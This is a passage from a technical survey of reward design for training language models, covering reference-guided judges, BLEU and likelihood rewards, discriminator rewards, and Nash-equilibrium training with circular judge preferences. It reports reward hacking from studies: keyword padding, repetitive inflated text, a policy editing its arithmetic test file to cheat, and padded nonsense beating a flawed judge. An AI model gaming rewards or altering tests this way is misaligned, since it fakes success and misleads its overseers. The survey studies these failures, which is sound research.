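Shi and colleagues also wrote a simpler prompt, RefMatch, in which they ask the judge only which response is more similar to the reference. They tested both prompts with 11 open-weight judges on 1,385 pairs of responses with human preference labels. GPT-4o wrote the references, and the judges saw each pair in both orders. The last column covers pairs in which the worse response was superficially appealing, for example because it had an engaging tone.

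| Prompt | Average accuracy | Accuracy on deceptive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompt, no reference | 72.3% | 61.7% |
| Earlier prompt that includes a reference | 74.0% | 66.3% |
| Shi and colleagues' prompt, no reference | 73.7% | 67.8% |
| RefMatch | 77.7% | 74.1% |
| RefEval | 79.1% | 74.9% |

The earlier prompt gave the judge little guidance on how to use the reference, and it performed barely better than a good prompt without a reference. RefMatch's accuracy shows that the better response was usually also the one closer to GPT-4o's answer. This holds for fixed responses, but may not once a policy is trained on similarity to that answer.

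Weak judges gained most from references. RefEval raised Mistral-7B's accuracy to 69.6%, from 61.2% with the new reference-free prompt. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen-2.5-14B's fell slightly. GPT-4o gained less than a percentage point from references it had written. Its accuracy on the deceptive pairs rose from 86.8% to 88.4% after an expert corrected 23 of those references. However, the expert worked on cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so changing a verdict could only raise its accuracy.

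An example answer helps in either judging format. When judges scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the reference raised their accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%. This 5.8-point gain is close to the 6.8-point gap between the earlier pairwise prompt and RefEval, so the reference didn't make up for not seeing the responses side by side.

### Training with the example in view

Shi and colleagues trained two policies in two stages. In the first, DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 instructions, and each policy learned to reproduce them token by token (supervised fine-tuning). In the second, each policy wrote five responses to each instruction, and a copy of it acted as judge, comparing all ten pairs of responses using the reference. DPO then made the best of the five responses more likely and the worst less likely.

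For comparison, the researchers repeated the second stage using ROUGE, BERTScore or ArmoRM to choose the best and worst responses. ROUGE measures the overlap of words and short phrases with the reference, BERTScore measures similarity of meaning to the reference, and ArmoRM is a scalar reward model.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
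|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| Then DPO with its own verdicts, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO with its own verdicts and the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

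Putting the reference in the judge's prompt added 2.3 to 5.6 points, though the smallest gain is within the margin of error. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on the same references and judging without them. Still, a policy judging itself with a reference did about as well as one trained with ArmoRM, which needed preference labels. The gains were largest on coding and mathematics, where a reference can also supply the correct answer. Each policy went through only one round of DPO on responses sampled in advance, so it had little opportunity to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

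When GPT-4o-mini wrote the references instead, Llama's final AlpacaEval score fell from 73.1 to 44.4, while its Arena-Hard score stayed at about 58. Most of the AlpacaEval loss came from imitating the weaker writer, since the score was already 28.7 instead of 53.9 after fine-tuning, before the judge gave any verdicts. The reference-guided judge still beat the reference-free one, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard.

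### Measuring closeness without a judge

If closeness to the example is a good enough reward, a formula can measure it with less computation. BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, counts how many of a response's words and short phrases also occur in the reference and penalises responses that are too short. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that BLEU agreed with human preferences 74.2% of the time when it used five references from different models. An 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 76.7%, and always choosing the longer response reached 65.1%.

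The researchers then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO, with one reference per prompt. Qwen2.5-7B's average over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 after training with the reward model and 40.0 after supervised fine-tuning. On creative tasks, it scored 66.7 when trained with BLEU and 67.2 when trained with the reward model, so rewarding overlap with a single example didn't noticeably hurt creative work.

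BLEU did worse in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It raised Qwen2.5-3B's average from 9.6 to 23.8, while supervised fine-tuning reached 26.7 and a reward model 28.8. This may be because the experiment used randomly chosen prompts, whereas Chang and colleagues trained on prompts where the policy's initial overlap with the reference was lowest, having found that BLEU worked best on these.

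Jiang and colleagues instead rewarded keywords from the reference, along with automatic checks of length and formatting, and reached 31.1. They also tested a simpler keyword reward, the share of the reference's keywords present in the response. The policy exploited this reward by padding its responses with more of the keywords, and its average was only 17.8. The full method compares the keyword mentions in order and divides the length of the longest matching sequence by the length of the longer list. If the reference mentions four keywords once each and a padded response mentions each of them twice, the score is 4/8 instead of 4/4. Padding therefore no longer helps, but the answer that leaves the chicken on the counter would still score well.

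Other methods reward the policy's reasoning for making the reference answer more likely. The policy writes some reasoning $z$ for the prompt $x$, the developer appends the reference answer $a^*$, and the reward is the probability the policy assigns to that answer, $\pi(a^*\mid x,z)$. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) explains that when only one wording is correct, this reward has the same expected value as a reward based on checking answers for correctness.

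The probability of a whole reference answer is close to zero when the answer is long. If the policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about $4\times10^{-20}$. *RLPR* (2025) instead uses the average token probability, here 0.8, which is also less sensitive to synonyms. If one token's probability is only 0.001 because the policy gives a synonym more probability, the whole answer's probability falls by a factor of 800, but the average falls only to 0.796.

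Another option is the logarithm of the probability, which is about −45 in this example. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, found that it was the only reward of this kind that worked for both short and long answers. On long answers, though, it did no better than supervised fine-tuning. The policy's reasoning shrank to almost nothing, so the policy mainly learned to reproduce the reference.

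These methods reward the policy for reasoning that leads to the example, so reasoning that leads to the cold-water method would receive less reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) scores the policy's own answer by how likely the policy would be to produce the reference after giving that answer. If the reward is instead based on the likelihood of the response itself, the policy can easily raise it by writing predictable text. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), a bonus of this kind made responses highly repetitive and more than three times as long, and their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

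### Matching many human examples at once

A single example can't show which of its features matter. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a large set of demonstrations instead. They train a second model, the discriminator, to tell demonstrations from the policy's responses, and keep training it as the policy changes. The reward is

$$r(x,y)=\mathbf{1}[y\text{ passes the check}]\cdot D(x,y),$$

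where $D$ is the discriminator's probability that a response is a demonstration. A response that fails the check, such as a set of unit tests, earns nothing however human it looks.

A judge that scores similarity to a reference relies on one example, whereas a discriminator's score $D$ depends on how common a feature is among the demonstrations and among the policy's responses. For an ideal discriminator, $D=\rho/(\rho+\pi)$, where $\rho$ and $\pi$ are those two frequencies. If 10% of human stories and 50% of the policy's are ominous, an ominous story gets 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. A tone found in 10% of human stories but only 2% of the policy's gets about 0.83. A judge whose one reference was ominous would favour ominous stories however many the policy had already written.

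Damani and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In bug fixing, it raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as those of human programmers. With only the unit tests as the reward, the policy reached similar accuracy but rewrote whole programs. Using only the discriminator's reward, which favors fixes that look human, didn't improve accuracy.

For stories, a judge checked whether the policy's story was better than a human one. The policy's win rate under a different, stronger judge rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories were ominous. A discriminator that read the full stories relied on their length, which made training unstable. Giving it short descriptions of plot, style and tone worked better.

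The third task let the policy cheat by editing the file that tested its arithmetic. The policy trained with the discriminator cheated in about 1% of cases, compared with more than 96% for policies trained on the test result alone, even when those had a KL penalty. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, not from people. The method still needs a way to check success, and nobody has a simple program that can check advice on thawing chicken.

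### Can a policy become better than its example?

The strongest objection to rewarding similarity to an example answer is that a better answer receives a lower reward than a copy, because it has to differ from the example. The policy may also increase its reward by copying the example's length, headings and phrasing, which are easier to learn than the judgement behind it.

Defenders reply that the example only has to be better than the policy's current responses. Suppose the example is worth 8 out of 10 and two responses are worth 3 and 5. The better response is closer to the example, so GRPO pushes the policy in the right direction. But once the policy has improved and the responses are worth 7 and 9.5, the worse one is closer, so GRPO pushes the policy toward it.

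The limit is less strict if the judge uses the example as a guide to quality and is allowed to prefer a response that improves on it. Whether judges do this in training is largely untested. Shi and colleagues' policies stayed well below DeepSeek-V3, which scored 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard. The stories in Damani and colleagues' experiment lost to human ones 78% of the time. The arithmetic task is a partial exception, since 10% of its demonstrations contained cheating and the trained policy cheated less often. But this was an improvement in honesty, and it doesn't show that a policy can learn to write better than its examples.

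Tests with weak references suggest what may happen when the policy's answers become better than the reference. Shi and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B references from the much weaker Tulu-2-7B. It judged 83.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 83.2% without a reference and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. (Elsewhere they give the figure without a reference as 80.3%, which would make the weak references more useful.) The weak references apparently didn't mislead the strong judge. BLEU, however, only measures overlap with the reference. Chang and colleagues found that with references from a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters, it agreed with people only 60.9% of the time, less often than the rule of choosing the longer response. Developers therefore have more reason to replace the references as the policy improves if they reward overlap than if they use a judge that can recognise a better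 answer.

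## The case for treating preferences as a game

The formats described so far assume that the responses to a prompt can be ranked from worst to best, but a pairwise judge's verdicts don't always form a ranking. The judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case its preferences are intransitive. Some researchers therefore treat training as a game between two policies, in which a policy scores whenever the judge prefers its response.

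### Why no single score can represent a circle

Suppose a judge compares three explanations of inflation. A is the most accurate, B the easiest to follow and C the shortest. The judge prefers A to B 80% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. Giving each explanation a single score can't represent this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

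A Bradley–Terry model cannot match all of these verdicts exactly. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit reproduces each response's total number of wins. A wins an average of 1.2 of its two comparisons, while B and C each win 0.9, so B and C get the same score and A's score is 0.41 higher.

| Preference | Judge | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 60% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% |
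| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The fit is 20 points too low on all three preferences, and more data of the same kind wouldn't improve it. The fit also depends on which pairs the developer collects. If comparisons between A and C are more than two and a half times as common as comparisons for each of the other two pairs, C gets the highest score instead of A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that the best-fitting reward model depends on the policy that wrote the responses. An ideal preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the verdict, doesn't depend on that policy.

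Preferences can form a circle even if every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C and two-thirds C to A. A consistent rater can hold at most two of these three preferences, so the percentages can add up to at most 200. In the example they add up to 210, so the judge must sometimes be inconsistent.

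Scores and win rates can also disagree when preferences contain no cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses that fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. A policy that writes the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third has an average score of 0.73. A policy that always writes the third has a lower average, 0.69, but beats the other policy in 50.5% of comparisons. The disagreement matters only if something prevents the policy from always writing the second response, which is best by either measure.

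### What each pairwise reward leads to

A pairwise reward depends on the opponent. The table shows how often each explanation of inflation wins against different opponents, counting a comparison with an identical response as half a win. The last column shows what the policy learns to write if nothing limits how much it can change.

| Opponent | A wins | B wins | C wins | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
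| Baseline A | 50% | 20% | 60% | C |
| Baseline B | 80% | 50% | 30% | A |
| Baseline C | 40% | 70% | 50% | B |
| All three equally often | 57% | 47% | 47% | A |

The policy learns a different response against each fixed baseline. If a developer keeps replacing the baseline with the response the policy has just learned, the baseline moves from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. The policy beats the baseline in every round, by 60%, 70% and 80%, yet ends up where it started.

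A has the highest win rate averaged over all three opponents, and the Bradley–Terry fit also ranks it first. But a policy that always writes A loses 60% of its comparisons with one that always writes C. Any policy that always writes the same response loses more than half of its comparisons with one of the other responses.

A Nash equilibrium is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Here, it writes A a third of the time, B a sixth of the time and C half of the time. Against this mixture, the three responses win

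$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & \tfrac13(0.5)+\tfrac16(0.8)+\tfrac12(0.4)=0.5,\\
\text{B:}\quad & \tfrac13(0.2)+\tfrac16(0.5)+\tfrac12(0.7)=0.5,\\
\text{C:}\quad & \tfrac13(0.6)+\tfrac16(0.3)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0.5.
\end{aligned}
$$

Since each response wins exactly half the time, any mixture of them does too.

When three responses beat each other in a circle, each one's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. B beats C 70% of the time, which is 20 points above even, so A's share is proportional to 20. In the same way, C's 60% against A gives B 10, and A's 80% against B gives C 30. C gets the largest share, although its average win rate is the same as B's.

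Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture can represent a divided population better than a single answer. In their example, three groups have preferences among three answers that together form a cycle. If one group makes up 32% of the population and the others 34% each, maximising a fitted reward leads the policy to give one answer every time, while the equilibrium gives the answers 34%, 34% and 32% of the time. If the first group becomes slightly larger than the others, the reward-trained policy switches entirely to another answer, but the equilibrium barely changes. A KL penalty would make the switch less abrupt, because such small score differences don't justify much drift from the reference policy.

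### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues propose training the policy toward the equilibrium directly. Their method uses a preference model $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$, the probability that response $y$ beats $y'$ on prompt $x$. This can be a model trained on human comparisons or a language model prompted to choose between two responses. Averaging over the responses that two policies write gives $P(\pi\succ\pi')$, the win rate of one policy against the other. The objective is

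$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

For each policy $\pi$, the inner minimum selects the opponent that does best against it. The outer maximum then selects the policy that does best against its own strongest opponent.

In practice, they add a KL penalty for each policy:

$$P_\beta(\pi\succ\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

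The penalty keeps the policy near responses like those used to train the preference model, where its predictions are likely to be more accurate. It can also keep the policy close to one that the developer already considers safe. Because the opponent pays the same price for drifting, the game remains symmetrical. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

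$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi)/\beta}.$$

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches this equilibrium by repeating three steps, where $\eta$ is the step size:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy to form an opponent, $\tilde\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}$.
2. Compute each response's win rate against that opponent, $P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)$.
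3. Start from the opponent and make responses with high win rates more likely, $\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}$.

Suppose the policy writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, and the reference policy writes all three equally often. With $\eta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the mixed opponent writes them 76%, 12% and 12% of the time. Against this opponent, A wins 52% of comparisons, B 29% and C 55%. The new policy writes A 78% of the time, B 10% and C 12%, so C, which beats A, becomes more likely.

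Munos and colleagues prove that if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the distance from the equilibrium after $T$ steps is at most

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\pi_T)\le\frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$, this bound takes about 80,000 steps to reach 0.01, and each step requires the exact win rate of every possible response. The version used for language models needs less computation. The policy generates one response, an approximate mixture of the current and starting policies generates another, and the policy's reward is the preference model's output minus the drift penalty. The policy plays against itself if the starting policy has no weight in the mixture, and against a fixed baseline if the starting policy has all the weight.

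In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, training against a mixture of the current policy and the starting policy worked best. PaLM 2 Large compared the summaries from the trained policies. The policy trained with a 12.5% weight on the starting policy beat one trained by pure self-play 59% of the time and one trained with a reward model 60% of the time. A policy trained only against the starting policy beat the self-play policy just 21% of the time. It did worse even against the starting policy itself, winning 94% of the time, compared with 98% for both the mixed-opponent and self-play policies.

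These results don't show that circular preferences mattered. The policy with the 12.5% weight beat every other policy in the comparison, so the best choice among them was a single policy rather than a mixture. Munos and colleagues also caution that they didn't tune each method separately and that the reward model and the preference model may have differed in quality.

### Using the policy's own responses as opponents

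The simplest opponent is the policy itself. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024), the reward for a response is its win rate against the policy's own samples, as in GRPO with sibling win rates:

$$r_t(y)=P(y\succ\pi_t).$$

A game normally needs two players, but training two policies against each other is often unstable and takes twice the memory. Swamy and colleagues show that one policy is enough. Because the game is symmetric, two players that start with the same policy and use the same update rule get the same updates and stay identical. Swamy and colleagues also prove that the average of the successive policies approaches the equilibrium, and does so faster when one response clearly beats all the others. In that case, the equilibrium is to write the best response every time, so treating training as a game doesn't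 change the goal.

Swamy and colleagues tested the method on games with three options and on simulated robots, but not on language models. In the three-option games, it found the equilibrium almost exactly, while training with a reward model nearly always ended with a single option. When they randomly reversed some verdicts on the robot tasks, the method matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. Fitting a reward model averages out some of this noise, whereas training directly on win rates passes it on to the policy.

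*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) adapted self-play to language models by training in large batches. In each round, the policy writes several responses to every prompt, and GPT-4 judges them along with its own responses. Training then makes the winners more likely relative to the losers, using only pairs with a large gap in quality. In the idealised version, the change in a response's log-probability should match its win rate against the previous policy.

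"Direct Nash Optimization" raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 7% to 33%. This shows that training a language model with a pairwise judge can work well, but not that the gain came from seeking an equilibrium. GPT-4 supplied both the verdicts and some of the responses, so the policy may have improved largely by learning from a stronger model.

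### Why self-play can circle while its average converges

When the policy is its own opponent, the response that earns the most reward changes as the policy changes.

| The policy writes | A wins | B wins | C wins | Becomes more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 80%, B and C 10% each | 52% | 28% | 56% | C |
| C 80%, A and B 10% each | 45% | 63% | 49% | B |
| B 80%, A and C 10% each | 73% | 49% | 35% | A |

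If the policy mostly writes A, training favours C. Once C becomes common, training favours B, and after that A again.

A short calculation shows why the policy needn't get any closer to the equilibrium. Without a KL penalty and with very small steps, each response's log-probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_t(y)=P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12.$$

Weighting each response by its equilibrium share $\pi^*(y)$ and adding gives

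$$\sum_y\pi^*(y)\,\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_t(y)=P(\pi^*\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12=0.$$

The right side is zero because, in this example, every response wins half its comparisons against the equilibrium. The left side is the rate at which $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t)$ shrinks, so the policy circles the equilibrium at a constant divergence. With larger steps of fixed size, the policy overshoots and spirals outward.

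The average of these policies still converges. Integrating the first equation from the start of training to time $T$ and dividing by $T$ gives

$$\frac{\log\pi_T(y)-\log\pi_0(y)}{T}=P(y\succ\bar\pi_T)-\tfrac12,$$

where $\bar\pi_T$ is the average policy over that period. The policy stays on a loop where no probability approaches zero, so the numerator on the left stays bounded while $T$ grows. The left side therefore shrinks to zero, and every response wins half the time against the average policy, which is what defines the equilibrium here.

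To use the average policy, the developer would have to store many past versions of the model and pick one at random for each response. Last-iterate convergence avoids this because the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

A real training run may not complete the cycle. If the policy writes B only 1% of the time, B is missing from 92% of groups of eight, so B's wins over C rarely affect training. If B disappears, C beats the only remaining alternative 60% of the time, and the policy may settle on C.

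### Conditions for the final policy to converge

Several methods from 2025 keep the policy from circling or converge faster than Nash-MD. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) first takes a trial step from the current policy. It then measures win rates against the trial policy and uses them to update the original policy. Each update therefore responds to an estimate of the opponent's next policy instead of its current one.

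If each response has its own adjustable parameter and the win rates are exact, the distance from the penalised equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as $(1-\eta\beta)^T$. With noisy win rates, the policy approaches the equilibrium at the same rate but stops at a distance that depends on the noise. The step size must satisfy

$$\eta\le\frac{1}{\beta+2n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of possible responses. With three responses and $\beta=0.1$, the largest allowed step halves the bound about every 49 steps. With a million possible responses, halving it takes about 14 million steps, and a language model can write far more than a million responses to most prompts. The guarantee therefore says little about how long training a language model would take.

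Zhou and colleagues also trained a language model with 2 billion parameters, using another model of the same size to supply the preferences. The resulting policy beat the reference policy 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Nash-MD. It also beat the Nash-MD policy in 53% to 56% of direct comparisons. One of the other methods did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but beat Nash-MD directly. Both of these trained policies beat the reference policy, so the preferences among the three don't form a cycle, although Zhou and colleagues call the result non-transitive.

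Optimistic multiplicative weights gets a similar benefit by using the latest win rates to predict the next ones. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method converges to the equilibrium of the original game, without a KL penalty. After an initial phase, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step, provided that the step is small enough and some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. The explanations of inflation meet the second condition, but it fails if the possible responses include gibberish that loses to everything, since no equilibrium would give gibberish any weight. The paper also cites a proof that convergence can be arbitrarily slow for a broad class of such methods, even in games with two options.

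Both guarantees assume that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, but changing one parameter in a neural network affects many responses at once. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) prove in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that, in plain self-play with such shared parameters, the final policy converges if the KL penalty is strong enough. The required strength depends on how sharply the policy responds to changes in its parameters, and on an assumption that the gradient stays large while the policy is far from its best response. When the penalty is too weak, the opponent can change faster than the policy adapts to it.

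Their proximal-point method removes the need for a strong penalty. It adds a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy, finds an approximate equilibrium of this more stable game, then updates the recent version and repeats. A simpler variant for language models replaces the recent version with a running average of past policies.

| Method | Equilibrium approached | Main condition | Convergence of the final policy |
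|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | With KL penalty | Exact win rates, shrinking steps | Distance falls as $1/T$ |
| Extragradient | With KL penalty | Step size below about $1/2n$ | Distance shrinks by a fixed proportion per step |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Without KL penalty | Some equilibrium includes every response | Fixed proportion per step after an initial phase |
| Self-play policy gradient | With KL penalty | Strong enough penalty | Fixed proportion with exact gradients, about $1/T$ with samples and growing batches |
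| Proximal point | With KL penalty | No minimum penalty | Converges with high probability |

The extragradient method can also approximate the equilibrium of the game without a penalty if $\beta$ is very small. Bringing the error below $\varepsilon$ then takes about $1/\varepsilon$ steps, ignoring the effect of the step size.

### What GRPO aims at with pairwise rewards

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, find a close connection to these games when each group has two responses. Since the winner's advantage is then always 1 and the loser's −1, the expected value of the reward term in GRPO's objective is

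$$2P(\pi\succ\pi_{\mathrm{old}})-1,$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the responses. Apart from the constants, this is the win rate that Munos and colleagues use.

The KL penalty works differently, however. Vojnovic and Yun show that near a stable policy, GRPO's penalty has the same gradient as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with the two policies in the opposite order from usual. A policy at which training can settle satisfies

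$$\pi(y)\left(1-\frac{2P(y\succ\pi)-1}{\beta}\right)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

for every response it writes. With DeepSeekMath's $\beta$ of 0.04, no response that the policy writes can beat the policy itself more than 52% of the time. If the reference policy writes the three explanations of inflation equally often, the solution is about 38% A, 16% B and 46% C, which is close to the equilibrium of 33%, 17% and 50%.

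With the reversed penalty, the policy still writes some losing responses. If A and B were the only options and the reference policy wrote each half the time, a policy trained with GRPO would end up writing A about 97% of the time. With the usual penalty at the same $\beta$, it would write B less than one time in a million.

Vojnovic and Yun analyse larger groups only for pointwise rewards, but part of their result extends easily to sibling win rates. These always average one half, so without division by the standard deviation, a response's expected advantage is $P(y\succ\pi)-\tfrac12$. This equals Swamy and colleagues' reward minus a constant for any group size.

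If the judge compares each pair once and always picks a winner, the division only rescales these advantages in groups of two or three. In larger groups, it gives extra weight to groups with circular verdicts. In a strict ranking of four responses, the response with two wins gets an advantage of 0.45. If the four responses win 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, which requires circular verdicts, each response with two wins gets an advantage of 1. GRPO may therefore settle somewhere other than the equilibrium.

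Training may also fail to converge. Vojnovic and Yun, who leave out the clipping rule, identify the policies that GRPO's updates would leave unchanged, but they don't prove that training reaches one. Without a KL penalty, GRPO with sibling win rates is close to plain self-play, which can cycle without converging. Tiapkin and colleagues' result covers groups of two with the usual KL penalty, so it doesn't directly apply to GRPO's reversed penalty or to larger groups.

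### When the judge's preferences are wrong

Flawed preferences can produce a bad equilibrium. Suppose the policy discovers a fourth explanation of inflation, D, that is padded nonsense but beats each of the others 90% of the time. The equilibrium is then to write D every time. The other pairwise rewards also favour D, so treating training as a game offers no protection here.

Treating preferences as a game can even work worse than ranking responses by their average win rate. Suppose A really is better than B, and B better than C, but the judge wrongly prefers C to A 60% of the time. The average win rate correctly favours A, while the equilibrium policy produces C, the worst response, half the time. If C beat A only 50.1% of the time, the policy would produce C even more often, about 60% of the time, but at 49.9% it would produce only A. The average win rate is much less sensitive to this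 mistake, since it favours A until C beats A more than 75% of the time.

Defenders can reply that no way of combining verdicts can correct a judge that consistently prefers nonsense. An equilibrium at least avoids the further error of forcing circular preferences into a ranking. When the judge clearly prefers one response to all others, the equilibrium is that response, which a good reward model would also favour, so the final answer is no worse.

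The KL penalty also reduces the effect of a wrong verdict. In one example, the reference policy writes A, B and C equally often and $\beta=0.1$. If C beats A 60% of the time, the penalised equilibrium writes A 44% of the time and C 37%. If A and C are evenly matched, it writes A 57% of the time and C 30%, and these shares change only slightly if either response gains a small lead. The penalty helps in this example because it pulls the policy toward the reference policy, which writes A a third of the time. It would help less if the reference policy seldom wrote good responses.

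Another reply is that a preference model may stay reliable for longer than a reward model. Rosset and colleagues warn that reward models become outdated as the policy's responses change, which leaves them open to reward hacking. Munos and colleagues expect a preference model to depend less on the policy that produced its training data, so a developer could keep it and add new comparisons as training proceeds. But they acknowledge that with limited data, its accuracy still depends on which responses people have compared. A policy could find responses that nobody has compared, and training toward an equilibrium would reward it for writing them if the judge wrongly preferred them.

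A developer can test whether the judge's circular preference matches human preferences by asking people to compare the same responses. If people also prefer C to A, a mixture of responses may represent their preferences better than any single one. If they prefer A, training toward the equilibrium rewards the policy for copying the judge's mistake.

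## How often pairwise judges contradict themselves, and whether it matters

The case for treating training as a game depends on the judge having circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) that persist when the developer repeats the comparisons. If such circles are rare or disappear on repetition, a ranking describes the judge's preferences well enough. For comparison, a judge that picked winners at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of three verdicts are circular.

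### Circles and contradictory ties

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for contradictions on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. They took answers from three models at a time and had GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-3.5-Turbo compare each pair twice in each order. They then averaged the win probabilities and counted anything between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. Without the tie rule, a judge can contradict itself only by preferring in a circle, such as A to B, B to C and C to A. The rule also makes it a contradiction to rate A equal to B and B equal to C but prefer A to C. The table gives the share of instructions with a contradiction.

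| The three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, circles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, circles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart in quality | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One far ahead of two close ones | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Two close ones far ahead of one | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

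Most of the contradictions therefore involve ties, and GPT-4-Turbo produced more of them when the models being compared were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rate of circles doesn't make it a good judge, because on more than 96% of instructions at least one of its three verdicts depended on which answer came first. Xu and colleagues suspect that once averaging has cancelled this effect, other fixed biases decide the outcome. A fixed bias can make verdicts consistent, since a judge that always picks the longer answer never contradicts itself.

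*TrustJudge* measures two kinds of inconsistency. The first is when a judge's scores disagree with its comparisons, for example when a response scored 3 beats one scored 4. This also includes pairs with equal scores and a clear winner, so some of the disagreement comes from rounding. The second is when comparisons within a set of four or five responses contradict each other, either in a circle (A beats B, B beats C, but C beats A) or through ties (A ties with B, B ties with C, but A and C don't tie). Before these were counted, the judge compared each pair in both orders, and the pair was treated as a tie if the two verdicts differed.

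| Judge | Scores against comparisons, before and after | Sets of four, before and after | Sets of five, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7%, 29.2% | 32.4%, 8.1% | 54.7%, 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7%, 23.8% | 20.3%, 3.8% | 37.0%, 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3%, 14.9% | 7.2%, 1.9% | 15.2%, 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0%, 22.6% | 11.7%, 2.8% | 24.3%, 6.0% |

For scores, the remedy is to use the judge's expected score on a 100-point scale. For comparisons, the developer adds up the judge's probabilities from both orders. Suppose the judge compares answers A and B. When A comes first, it gives A a 55% chance of being better, B 35% and a tie 10%. When B comes first, it gives them 40%, 50% and 10%. The printed verdicts would count as a tie because the first favors A and the second favors B. But the summed probabilities are 0.95 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.20 for a tie, so A wins.

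This removes many contradictions by removing ties, which doesn't guarantee that the new verdicts are right. Agreement with human-checked labels rose from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 72.1% to 78.9% for the smallest judge. But a tie always counted as wrong when there was a winner in the labels, so breaking ties at random would also have raised agreement on those pairs.

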